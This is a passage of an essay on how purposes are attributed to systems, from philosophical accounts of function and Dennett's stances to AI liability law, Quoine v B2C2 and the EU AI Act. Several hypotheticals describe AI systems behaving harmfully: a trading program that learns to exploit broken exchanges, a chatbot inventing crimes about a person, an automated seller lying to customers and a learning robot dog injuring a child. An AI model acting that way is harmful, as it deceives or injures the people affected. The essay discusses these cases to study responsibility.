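In the middle column, nothing counteracts the repair, and the rejections were a regular result that served no goal. In the right-hand column, new obstacles replace the old one until spending returns to its earlier level. The department's goal, in the 1943 sense, is then that level of spending. Rejecting valid claims is only a means to it, and the number rejected varies from 200 to 450 as claims rise. A critic who called the worst result the purpose would be wrong in both columns.

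One defence in Alexander's comments comes close to the 1943 definition. Jared Peterson quoted the systems theorist Donella Meadows, who held that the best way to deduce a system's purpose is to watch how it behaves for a while. He added that some systems seem to adapt when people push against them, and continue towards goals that nobody intended. Alexander accepted that this made sense for systems that nobody designed. It also makes sense for the benefits department. The officials who add the checks may never have heard of the people whose claims they reject, and a program that adjusted its own checks to meet a budget would behave the same way without any official deciding to reject a valid claim.

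### Failures that people know about

The accusation can become more plausible with time. A commenter called Rob pointed out that Beer was a consultant whose clients kept defending failing systems by repeating what the systems were for. Rob argued that once the clients knew the results, keeping the system amounted to accepting them. He cited a joke about a man who gets another cat from the shelter each time coyotes eat his outdoor cat, until a neighbour remarks that he seems to be feeding shelter cats to coyotes.

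Alexander replied that he rarely saw anyone cite good intentions as a reason to leave a system alone. People who defend a failing programme are more likely to say it needs more money or that the proposed reform would make things worse. He is probably right, but an overseer can check those claims more easily than a claim about good intentions.

Suppose the benefits system starts in January. By March, appeal tribunals have overturned hundreds of its rejections. In April an auditor tells the department that the address check is to blame and that a programmer could repair it in two weeks. The rejections up to then are very weak evidence of what the officials want, because the officials may not have known about the fault. If the check is still there the following April, another 2,400 people have lost money to a fault that the department knew about. Either some official wants the savings, or nobody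 with the power to order the repair thinks it worth two weeks of a programmer's time, or there is an obstacle the auditor doesn't know about.

So a known failure can persist without being evidence against the people who run the system. The hospital's managers have known for decades that a third of its patients die, but they don't know how to save them. If 30 of the 300 deaths happen because the laboratory mixes up samples, and the managers have read the report about it, those 30 deaths are evidence against them, like the rejected claims.

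The evidence concerns the people who could have acted. A hospital manager who can't afford a second laboratory technician may have asked for one every year, in which case the evidence concerns whoever sets the hospital's budget. An overseer can use Beer's nested systems to go up one level at a time and ask at each who knew and what they could change.

The evidence also shows only that somebody tolerated a result, which is a weaker conclusion than the usual accusation that they intended it. Courts have their own standards for inferring intention. To show even tolerance, an auditor has to write early to a named official, stating what the fault is and what the repair would cost. Whether the official then repairs it, explains why not, or doesn't reply, next year's auditor will have evidence besides the rejection rate.

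## 1971–1987: functions without designers and goals as useful interpretations

An auditor who calls an address check faulty already has some idea of what the check is for, and can usually get that idea from the people who set it up. Biologists have no designer to ask, since they say that the heart is for pumping blood without believing that anyone designed it. They also do not mean that each part of the heart has a goal in the 1943 sense, because a heart valve opens and shuts without steering towards anything. In the 1970s and 1980s, philosophers tried to explain what makes such claims true, and their answers also apply to the parts of machines.

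Nagel, who had also set out conditions for goal-directed systems, thought that describing a part's function meant describing what the part is necessary for. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, he took "the heart has the function of pumping blood" to mean that animals with circulation pump blood only if they have a heart. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, objected that his left kidney has the function of removing waste from his blood, although his right kidney could normally do the job alone. If a part had to be necessary to have a function, neither kidney would have that function in a person with two.

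### Three accounts of one strip

Many older thermostats contain a bimetal strip, two thin layers of different metals bonded together. One metal expands more than the other when heated, so the strip bends as it warms and breaks the heater's circuit at the set temperature. The strip may also click, so why is switching the heater its function when clicking is not?

The American philosopher Larry Wright answered questions of this kind in an article of 1973, which Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits with having "decisively re-oriented" the debate. On Wright's definition, the function of X is Z if

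- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

The strip is there because it switches the heater, and the switching is a result of the strip being there. The strip's presence also produces a click, but the click is not why the strip is there. Wright meant "because" to cover both natural selection and a designer's choice, so that hearts and strips could have functions in the same sense.

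Cummins argued that scientists mention functions to explain what a whole system can do, not why its parts are there. A part has the function of doing Z, relative to some capacity of the system, if it can do Z and a good analysis of that capacity relies on its ability to do so. He compared this to an assembly line, where each worker's function is whatever that worker contributes to the finished product. The house's capacity to stay near 20 °C depends on the strip's capacity to make and break a circuit, the heater's capacity to give off heat, and how they are connected. Functions are therefore always relative to an analysis. The strip's function is to click in an explanation of how a light sleeper in the house can tell that the heating has gone off.

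Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, looked to history. She introduced the idea of a *proper function* in a 1984 book and restated it in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989). Roughly, an item has the proper function of doing Z if

- it is a copy of earlier items that did Z, and it exists partly because they did, or
- something whose own function was to get Z done produced it as a means of doing so.

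Most bimetal strips meet the first condition, since factories kept copying them because earlier ones switched heaters. The second condition covers new inventions. Millikan holds that people's intentions have proper functions, so an engineer's intention to switch a heater can pass that function on to a new kind of device.

For an ordinary working strip, all three accounts assign the purpose its designer intended. To see where they differ, suppose an engineer bonds brass to the steel contact arm of a plain heater switch, only to stop it rusting. The arm now bends in a warm room and happens to cut the heater off at about 20 °C. Nobody at the factory notices, but customers find their rooms stay comfortable, so the model sells well and the factory makes thousands more. Suppose also that a fire in a scrapyard fuses two bits of metal into an identical strip, which falls across the terminals of a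 discarded heater and starts controlling it.

| Strip | Did a designer mean it to switch the heater? | Wright: is that its function? | Cummins | Millikan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working copy of an established design | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy that left the factory cracked | Yes | Not as he words it | No | Yes |
| First brass-backed arm | No | No | Yes | No |
| Later copies that sell because rooms stay comfortable | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
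| Scrapyard strip | No | No | Yes | No |

The factory's engineers could sincerely say that the brass is there to stop rust. If one of them replaced the brass with rustproof paint, the customers would soon complain, and the engineer would find that the arm had acquired a function nobody had designed it to have.

Millikan accepts the result for the scrapyard strip. In her own example, stray molecules form an exact double of the reader by chance. She says that pumping blood would not be the function of the double's heart, because the heart has no history. She compares the heart to fool's gold, which has the marks of gold but isn't gold. She also points out that nothing so complicated actually turns up without the right kind of history, which makes the case less worrying for biology. But someone who has to predict what the scrapyard heater will do needs only Cummins's account.

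### Parts that cannot do their job

A safety cut-out may sit in a heater for twenty years without tripping, because the heater never overheats. On Cummins's account it still has a function, since he requires only that the part be able to do its job in the right circumstances.

The cracked strip, by contrast, can't switch anything, so it has no function in Cummins's sense, at least relative to keeping the house warm. Cummins admits that people may say a useless device's function is to prevent accidents, meaning that its designer intended it to. He sets such intentions aside because brains have no designers, and because real and intended functions may differ in things such as social institutions and complex computers.

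Millikan thinks this leaves out the most important fact about functions, which is that things can fail to perform them. A can opener that won't open cans is still a can opener, and a diseased heart that can't pump is still supposed to pump. Resemblance to working items doesn't explain this, because a piece of driftwood may look just like an oar without being one, and a can opener built on a new principle may fail to work and also resemble no earlier can opener. On her account, the cracked strip is defective because the strips it was copied from switched heaters, and that remains true whatever this one does.

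Under Wright's definition, taken literally, the strip is there because that particular strip switches the heater, which a cracked one never did. A defender can sensibly reply that the cracked strip is there because strips of its kind switch the heater. But the defender must then explain what makes it one of that kind, and the obvious answer, that the factory copied it from the others, is close to Millikan's view.

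A repairer can use both remaining accounts, Millikan's to explain why the strip counts as broken and Cummins's to help work out what will happen in the house until someone replaces the strip.

### Leaks, sundials and clouds

In 1976 the philosopher Christopher Boorse gave a counterexample to Wright. A gas hose in a scientist's apparatus leaks, and the escaping gas knocks the scientist out before he can mend the leak. The leak is still there because it lets out gas, and the gas escapes because of the leak, so both of Wright's conditions seem to hold. Yet nobody would say that the leak has a function. Millikan's account does not give it one, since the leak is not a copy of earlier leaks and nothing produced it in order to release gas.

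Cummins raises the opposite problem with a stone that falls from a ruined building and lodges upright in a mosaic, where local people use its shadow for centuries to tell the time. He says that telling the time is the stone's function, although the stone isn't there because it does so. Wright could reply that people would have removed the stone long ago if it had been useless, which explains why it is *still* there. That works if they ever thought of moving it. If they didn't, Wright has to say that they have a purpose for the stone but that it has no function, and I expect most people who tell the time by it would disagree.

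Cummins also doubted that what a part does can ever explain its presence. A machine has its strip because the designer believed it would work, and an organism has a part because its genes specify it, whether or not it is useful. Many single-celled freshwater animals have a contractile vacuole, a small sac that pumps out the water that would otherwise burst them. Some marine species have one too, although they have no excess water to remove. He says natural selection cannot alter a genetic plan, though it "can trim the set" of plans. This is a good point about how one animal comes to have its vacuole. But trimming does help explain why freshwater animals with vacuoles are common and those without them are not, which is all Millikan's argument requires.

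Her counterexample to Cummins is the role of clouds in the water cycle. Clouds make rain, which fills rivers, wets the soil and lets plants grow. We explain how the soil stays moist partly by citing the clouds' capacity to make rain, so on Cummins's account making rain is arguably their function, even though clouds aren't *for* anything.

Cummins has a partial defence against trivial functions. He says that an analysis is more worthwhile the simpler the parts' capacities are than the whole's, the more they differ from the whole's in kind, and the more the parts' organisation matters. This counts against saying that the heart's function is to add a throb to the noise of the circulation, because that explanation only adds noises together. It less clearly rules out saying that clouds have the function of making rain, since evaporation, condensation and rainfall must happen in a certain order.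 Cummins could accept that clouds have this function, and Millikan agrees that they *function as* rain-makers in the water cycle, denying only that they have a purpose. If he does, the two are largely describing different things, and it would be a mistake to treat evidence for one as evidence for the other. McClamrock, in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, tries to combine the two accounts by accepting Cummins's central point and adding a requirement about the part's history.

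### Predicting from physics, design or desire

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett was more interested in whole systems than in parts. From a 1971 essay to his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, he described three ways of predicting what something will do.

- **Physical stance:** work out the behaviour from the materials and the laws of physics.
- **Design stance:** assume that the thing will work as its design requires.
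- **Intentional stance:** treat the thing as having beliefs and desires, and assume that it will act rationally on them.

Someone in a room at 17 °C can predict that the heater will come on by calculating how far the thermostat's metal strip bends (the physical stance), by reading the manual, or by supposing that the thermostat wants the room at 20 °C and can tell that it is colder. The physical stance takes the most work, but it is the only one of the three that still gives the right answer when someone has reversed the wiring.

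Predicting a system's behavior from its supposed desires takes less knowledge than predicting it from its design. Suppose Samuel's checkers program can give up one piece and take three in return. An opponent who assumes that the program wants to win can foresee the exchange without reading its code, and could make the same prediction about a quite different program. Someone working from the design has to calculate the scores, and has to start again if Samuel replaces the scoring formula. In the end game, however, the opponent would expect the program to finish the game off, while someone working from the scoring rules would expect it to dither, as such programs did. The intentional stance is a short cut that depends on the system being good at getting what the predictor thinks it wants.

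It also depends on choosing the right desire to attribute. For the windowsill thermostat, that is keeping the sill, not the room, at 20 °C, and a predictor would have to infer this from something like the lamp test. Researchers have since tried to make such inferences mathematical.

Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, notes that critics attacked the idea that intentionality depends on a stance we are free to adopt or not. A predictor who adopts the stance cannot decide whether the predictions come true, even though the idea can make it sound as if a thermostat has a goal only when someone chooses to give it one. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, defends describing natural selection in intentional terms, saying that without such language we would miss "the pattern that permits prediction and supports counterfactuals". If that is right, the pattern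 exists whether or not anyone adopts the stance.

### A coin machine in Panama

Dennett uses a drinks machine to show how much a device's function can depend on its circumstances. The machine contains a detector that accepts US quarters, but it rejects some good quarters and accepts certain metal slugs. We count accepting a slug as a mistake, but nothing in the mechanism marks it as one, because the detector responds to properties such as weight, thickness, diameter and material, and a good enough slug has the right ones. It is a quarter detector rather than a quarter-or-slug detector because its designers, builders, owners and users want it to detect quarters.

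Dennett then imagines the coin detector being shipped to Panama. He reports that US mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters between 1966 and 1984, so standard vending machines could not tell the two apart. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chooses the detector because it accepts quarter-balboas, then accepting them is its function from the first coin it receives there.

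Suppose the same bag of 1,000 coins, 990 US quarters and 10 quarter-balboas, goes through the machine in both countries, and the detector accepts them all.

| Place and use | Correct acceptances | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| United States, to detect quarters | 990 | 10 |
| Panama, to detect quarter-balboas | 10 | 990 |

The detector does the same thing 1,000 times in each place. An engineer testing it on a bench could discover every property it responds to and still not know whether it was making 10 mistakes or 990.

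The accounts of function differ on a coin detector that reaches Panama through a shipping error. Dennett, following Millikan, says that its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa would mean nothing, because nobody has yet selected it for that job. On his view, it gains the new function once someone sees that it is useful and keeps it for that reason. Cummins could say that it has the function as soon as it helps the drinks machine to sell drinks for local money. The difference would matter in a dispute about whether the supplier had delivered a faulty detector, where the supplier could truthfully say that the mechanism had not changed since it left the factory.

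### What a thermostat believes

The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". The blog post *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks* (2012) summarises the thermostat as having three possible beliefs, that the room is too hot, too cold or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK.

McCarthy considered it *legitimate* to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* when it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He thought such ascriptions were most straightforward for machines with a known structure, such as thermostats, and most useful for machines whose structure is very incompletely known.

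Nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it. McCarthy later defended including such easy cases by comparing their omission to starting the number system at two because nobody needs to count nothing or one thing. His harder case is a computer program for which the engineers have the complete listing. They could in principle work out its behaviour by simulating it, but they may be unable to observe its present state, the simulation may be a billion times too slow, and no finite number of simulations would establish a general statement about what it does. Ascribing beliefs and goals may also bring them closer to the structure the designer had in mind, which makes the program easier to debug. An engineer can sometimes diagnose a fault as a false belief before looking for the code that produced it.

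This works quite well for the two thermostat faults described at the start. On a cold day, the thermostat on the windowsill "thinks" a room at 24 °C is too cold, so the repairer should check the sensor. The miswired one "knows" the room is too hot but heats it anyway, so the repairer should check the connection between the sensor and the heater.

McCarthy also wanted to distinguish a deliberate action from something that merely happens. He proposed that an output is deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. A thermostat set to 20 °C heats a room that is at 19, and if somebody had set it to 12 it would not. The difficulty is that in a house set to 12 all winter, the room would not have been at 19 in the first place, and the heater might well have been on. McCarthy's answer is that such statements are true within a simplified theory, in which we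 can change one quantity and leave the rest alone. His toy example is

u = f(x, y, z), with f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5

Within the theory, u would be 5 if x were 2, although changing x in the world might also change y. He thought people reason within a theory like this all the time, as when two ski instructors agree that a pupil would not have fallen if he had bent his knees. They rely on a shared theory of skiing rather than trying to imagine an entire alternative world.

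### Searle's objection and the sleeper's robot

The American philosopher John Searle quoted McCarthy's remark about thermostats in 1980 and thought it absurd. For Searle, the study of the mind begins with the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. He held that machines have at most *derived* intentionality, meaning that their states are about something only because people use or interpret them that way. An encyclopedia, for example, contains information only for its readers. If someone loads it into a computer that answers questions, Searle would say the answers still mean something only to the people who ask.

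The windowsill thermostat partly supports him. We can say that it wants the room at 20 °C and falsely believes that the room is as cold as the sill, or that it wants the sill at 20 °C and has no false beliefs. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, so testing the thermostat with a lamp or an open window cannot show which is correct. We prefer the first description because the owner and the designers cared about the room. The meaning of "false" here therefore does come from people, although the thermostat would respond to the lamp in the same way however we described it.

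McCarthy could more easily defend ascribing a belief to a thermostat as useful than as legitimate by his own test, which requires the ascription to express the same information about a machine as about a person. A person who believes that a room is too cold can usually also worry about the baby, put on a jumper or wonder who left the window open, so the belief seems to tell us more about a person than about a thermostat. McCarthy refused in advance to discuss objections of the form "unless it also does X". He preferred to ascribe mental qualities one at a time and thought it a mistake to demand a whole mind first.

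Dennett replied to Searle by arguing that our own intentionality is derived too. He imagines someone who hibernates until 2401 in a capsule, inside a robot built to protect it. Nobody will be awake to steer the robot, so it must find energy, avoid danger, bargain with other robots and make its own plans. On Searle's view, all of the robot's apparent goals derive from the sleeper's. But biologists such as Richard Dawkins similarly describe people as survival machines that natural selection built to preserve their genes. Dennett concludes that if being built for a purpose makes the robot's goals derived, ours are derived as well.

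Searle's natural answer is that genes and selection want nothing, so they have no goals from which ours could derive. Dennett accepts that selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but replies that it can still favour hearts for pumping and not for their sound, and that this is enough to give hearts a function. He also accepts that his view leaves no further fact about which of two interpretations is right when the evidence supports both equally well, whether they concern a person's thoughts or a coin detector in transit. This is easy to believe about the detector but much harder to believe about oneself, and it conflicts with Taylor's point that people know their own purposes without having to observe what they do.

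Before entering the capsule, the sleeper need not settle whether the robot's goals are its own. Dennett notes that the robot will derive subsidiary goals from its main one, that some of its projects may be ill-advised, and that another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission. Even if Searle is right that all these goals are borrowed, the robot could still leave the capsule without power.

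## 2004–2026: who answers for an automated system

Dennett's sleeper is unconscious while the robot travels, bargains and makes its own plans. If the robot ran somebody over in 2300, the sleeper could do nothing about it, and the robot's engineers would be long dead. Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn put living people in much the same position. He thought such machines would sometimes do harm for which it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible.

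### The argument from lost control

Matthias starts from the idea that someone can fairly be held responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator when it hands over the machine and its manual. Someone who burns the house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because buyers don't expect candles to explode.

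Sometimes neither has control. Matthias imagines a technician steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost.

He then supposes that the vehicle learns. It photographs each stretch of ground, records how hard it was to cross, and avoids ground that looks similar to the difficult stretches. If it falls into a hole now, the operator can say that she gave no such command. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on pictures it took after it reached Mars. Matthias gives three more examples:

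- An office lift that adapts to traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money.
- A program that diagnoses lung cancer, in places with no experienced pathologist, tells a healthy patient that they have cancer.
- A robot dog discovers that galloping saves its battery, gallops through a flat and injures a child.

The makers of learning machines have less control than earlier programmers had. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect and correct every instruction, but someone who trains a neural network cannot read what it has learned from its many numerical weights and has to test it from outside. A machine that keeps learning by trial and error after delivery may have changed by the time anyone has tested it, and its errors are part of how it improves. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines,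 which he thinks unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

Matthias moves rather quickly from being unable to predict an event to having no control over it. The lift's manufacturer can't predict who will be stranded on which floor, but could estimate how many people a year will wait half an hour. Matthias considers and rejects this kind of estimate, because a statistic about how well most lifts perform is no guarantee against errors. That is true, but people often answer for risks without knowing how they will turn out. A builder who throws rubble off a roof is responsible for the injuries it causes, even though he can't predict whom it will hit.

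### Replies to Matthias

The most natural reply to Matthias is that people are responsible because they chose to use the machine, just as the builder is responsible because he chose to throw the rubble. Wiener made the same argument when he warned that officials would use machines to escape blame for dangerous decisions. The reply works well for the robot dog, because somebody at the factory decided to sell families with small children a machine that could change its own gait, and somebody could have limited its speed.

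It works less well for the cancer program. Suppose a rural clinic with no pathologist tests 1,000 people, of whom 20 have cancer, and the program finds all 20 but also raises 50 false alarms. The clinic was right to use the program, and the programmer was right to prefer false alarms to missed cancers. Both can explain their choices to the 50 people, and owe them an explanation. But neither did anything wrong, so the 50 have no one to blame, even though the clinic and the programmer are responsible for their choices.

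Under strict liability, a company compensates the people its product or activity harms even if it took every reasonable care, so the victims would at least have somebody to pay them. A court can order a blasting company to pay for a neighbour's broken windows without thinking badly of it, simply because whoever profits from the blasting should bear its costs. The rule looks as unjust as blaming the innocent only if moral and legal responsibility are treated together, as Matthias mostly does. But having to pay can discourage the use of beneficial machines. If the clinic had to pay $2,000 for each of the 50 false alarms, it would owe $100,000 and might close the service, leaving 20 cancers undiagnosed. A public insurance fund could avoid this, and Matthias mentions insurance and taxation as ways of spreading the cost of accidents.

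A more radical reply is that there is no gap. If somebody was careless, we can blame them, and otherwise it was an accident. Nobody is responsible for the vehicle that the technician lost in the sandstorm, and Matthias doesn't see a gap there. On this view, the same should hold when the vehicle learns.

Harm done by a machine can seem different from harm done by a sandstorm because a machine's behaviour can look like wrongdoing. We would blame a person who lied to a customer to close a sale, and an automated seller that does the same seems to call for blame too. Someone who denies the responsibility gap has to say that this reaction is a mistake unless it leads to a careless person. That is plausible for the lift. It is harder to accept when a company profits from the lies, every employee did a small part of the work with reasonable care, and nobody's share seems to deserve the blame that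 the whole does. But companies without computers can also do harm in this way, so learning machines did not create the difficulty, though they make it more common.

So Matthias probably shows that nobody is to blame for some harms, though fewer than he thought. Even in those cases, he doesn't rule out that someone should explain the harm, repair it or pay for it.

### How the law supplies a purpose

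Courts have long dealt with purposes that nobody can observe. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that legal intent was never just a matter of someone's state of mind. In the American case of Lucy v. Zehmer, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable buyer to think he was serious. American statutes also recognise contracts made between "electronic agents" without human review. According to Gervais and Nay, the decision to use the system for business supplies the necessary intent.

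Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, describe two ways the law can assess conduct without relying on a real intention. It can ascribe an intention, for example by treating someone who knew that an injury was substantially certain as if they had wanted it. Or it can apply an objective standard, comparing what the person did with what a reasonable person would have done.

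Another possibility is to make the machine a legal person, as the European Parliament suggested in 2017 for the most sophisticated robots. But Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that this is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have been given legal personality, she writes, but always through human officeholders who can be located, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. AI agents, by contrast, act in the world without legal status, sometimes with no identifiable human in the responsible position. If an agent were a legal person, a claimant could name it in a lawsuit but would still need to find a human being or some money behind it.

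### Quoine v B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows how hard it can be to find the relevant human purpose, even with a program much simpler than those that worried Matthias. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that customers had someone to trade with. It made about 98% of the market-making trades, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges.

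On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update this program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders in ether and bitcoin. Existing orders gradually ran out. By the night of 19 April so few remained that Quoine's system wrongly flagged two customers, who had borrowed ether from Quoine, as unable to cover their loans. It automatically began buying ether for them at the best price available.

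The best price available was soon that of B2C2, another trading firm. B2C2's software worked out its prices from the orders already on the exchange and could not run without any. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had therefore written in a "deep price" for it to use when there were too few, of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309.2518 ether for about 3,092.5 bitcoin. At the market rate it would have received

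309.2518 × 0.04 = about 12.4 bitcoin

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its own terms said that a completed order was irreversible. B2C2 sued.

Quoine relied mainly on the law of mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about one of its terms and the other side knew. If the other side did not know but ought to have known, a court may set the contract aside, provided that side also behaved unconscionably. But these trades happened around midnight, when nobody at B2C2 was watching. If only what the traders knew at that moment counted, the rule would never apply to firms that traded by computer.

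Four of the five judges therefore looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. They asked whether he wrote the program knowing, or having reason to know, that only someone making a mistake would accept the price, and whether he meant to exploit that. They also counted anything he learned between writing the program and the trades, because otherwise a programmer could discover a fault at the exchange and let the software go on profiting from it.

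They justified this by saying the program was deterministic. It always gave the same output for the same input and could not develop responses of its own. Since it did only what Boonen had programmed it to do, they could trace the trade back to his reasons for writing the instruction that produced it. The trial judge had found that Boonen included the deep price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen knew the exchange might run out of orders, but he thought a trade at that price was unlikely and hadn't thought about customers with loans. He therefore lacked the knowledge that Quoine needed to prove.

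The majority also held that the two customers had made no mistake about a term of the contract. Their programs had worked as designed, and the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not break down. B2C2 won its contract claim, but the court rejected its separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust.

The important part of the court's description is that B2C2's software could not develop its own responses. Giving the same output for the same input is not enough to justify the court's method, because a trained neural network with fixed weights and no randomness does that too. Nobody wrote the network's responses, so there may be no instruction whose author a court can question. Samuel's checkers program could develop its own responses, so by the court's reasoning his knowledge would be a poor guide to why it made a particular move.

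*Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on unilateral mistake in Singapore, discusses systems that fall outside the court's category and run with no human in the loop. A trading program might learn to make money by posting absurd prices whenever an exchange is short of orders, because broken systems accept them, even if its programmer never thought of this. Under the majority's test, nobody knew that the buyers were mistaken, so the contracts would stand even though the program had learned to profit from such mistakes.

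### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, would have set the trades aside. He agreed that there was no mistake about a term in the usual sense, but thought the court should adapt the more flexible rules of equity to trading by computer. Under his test, the court asks what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. The answer was clear, because at 6.15 the next morning Boonen had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

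The majority gave that email little weight because Boonen wrote it after the trades. Mance replied that their approach would require a programmer either to foresee the particular failure, which is impossible, or to believe that no trade at that price could ever be genuine. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and he did not accept that traders had submitted to them unconditionally. He also did not think Quoine's carelessness decided the case, because a mouse eating through the cable could have caused the same failure.

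Mance's test works better for the program that learned to exploit broken exchanges, because it doesn't depend on what the programmer had in mind, but it creates uncertainty. The majority thought that people who agree to trade by algorithm, without bargaining for a right to review the results, should accept what the algorithms do. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Mance answered that a court applying equity can refuse to undo a trade when undoing it would hurt an innocent third party. His test is easy to apply to a price 250 times the market rate, but it would be much harder to apply at one and a half times, when a sudden shortage could also explain the price.

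### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes companies state a system's purpose beforehand, whereas the majority in Quoine had to reconstruct a programmer's purpose after a dispute. Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider means it for, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. The provider is roughly the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Intended purpose is therefore the designer's intention in a public form. If a company advertises its software for choosing job applicants, that use counts as an intended purpose even if the manual says the software is only for entertainment.

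This statement largely decides whether a system is high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A system may be high-risk because it is a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do, or because it is a safety component of such a product. It may also be high-risk because the provider intends it for a sensitive use listed in the Act, in areas that include education, employment, policing and access to public benefits. The Act makes exceptions for systems that pose little risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task.

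The same ranking software could therefore be high-risk if its provider sells it for sorting job applications but not if it is sold for sorting recipes. The benefits system discussed earlier would very likely be high-risk if it used AI to decide who was eligible, whatever spending target it turned out to be steering towards. Classifying a system by its intended purpose makes sense before anyone has used it, when there is no behaviour to examine. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to consider foreseeable misuse.

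General-purpose models don't fit this arrangement well. One model can write a poem, rank job applicants and assess a benefits claim, and its developer may not have had any of these uses particularly in mind. The Act deals with this partly by placing separate duties on the developers of such models, with heavier ones for the most capable. It also makes a company that chooses a high-risk use for a general-purpose system take on the provider's duties for that use, though the company may know very little about how the developer trained the model. A manager who pastes 40 job applications into a chatbot may not realise that she has chosen a regulated use.

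The high-risk duties do not yet apply. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

### Foreseeable use, later learning and the autonomy defence

Breaking the AI Act leads mainly to fines, so someone injured by a system needs a different kind of law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 counts software as a product, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

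Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court considers the product's reasonably foreseeable uses, which may go well beyond those the manufacturer intended. It also considers how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product's safety, whereas Matthias's manufacturers excused themselves by saying that the machine had changed since it left the factory.

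The robot dog is a fairly easy case. Parents are entitled to expect that a toy will not learn to run down children, and the directive covers injuries. The executive in the lift would receive no compensation under the directive, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. A patient with a false cancer diagnosis might recover for a medically recognised psychological injury, but would have to show that the program was less safe than people could expect, which could be difficult if its makers had clearly stated its error rate. Manufacturers also keep some defences. In most circumstances, for example, they are not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

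California's AB 316, in force since the start of 2026, addresses Matthias's excuse more directly. A defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that somebody else shares the fault.

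A defendant who can't argue that the AI acted by itself may argue instead that nobody could have foreseen what it did. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, predicts that developers will call the path to an injury too novel or obscure to foresee, and contends that accepting this argument would put responsibility in the wrong place. The outcome depends heavily on how specifically one describes the event. Nobody at the factory foresaw that the robot dog would start galloping to save its battery and run into a child, but anyone could foresee that a heavy toy that changes how it moves might hit someone. If courts require that the exact sequence of events was foreseeable, Matthias's responsibility gap reappears in negligence law.

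### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin, two professors at Yale Law School, want to base AI law on foresight of the general kind. Many legal rules require an intention, and AI programs have none, at least not as people do, so a company could escape such a rule by giving the job to a program. To prevent this, they propose to treat the program as a risky agent working for people, and to judge those people by objective standards. In their view, replacing a human worker with software should not lighten anyone's duty of care.

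Under this proposal, a program would be presumed to intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions when a legal rule requires intention. If a human being would be judged on whether they acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly, the test for a program would be whether the people who designed, maintained or used it took reasonable care. Stricter existing duties would still apply. For example, a company that gives financial advice as a client's trustee would owe the client the highest standard of care whether a person or a program gave the advice.

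Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation. Someone asks a chatbot to list a person's crimes, and it invents several. In American law, a public figure who sues over a false statement must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The rule protects speakers who might otherwise keep quiet for fear of making an honest mistake. Ayres and Balkin argue that a program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. They would treat the chatbot like a badly designed product, and ask whether its developers chose the training material carefully, tested it, filtered its answers and warned its users. A user who publishes the false list is a human with intentions, so the ordinary rules would mostly apply. If the user wrote the question to get defamatory material about a public figure, true or not, Ayres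 and Balkin think the law should count that as actual malice.

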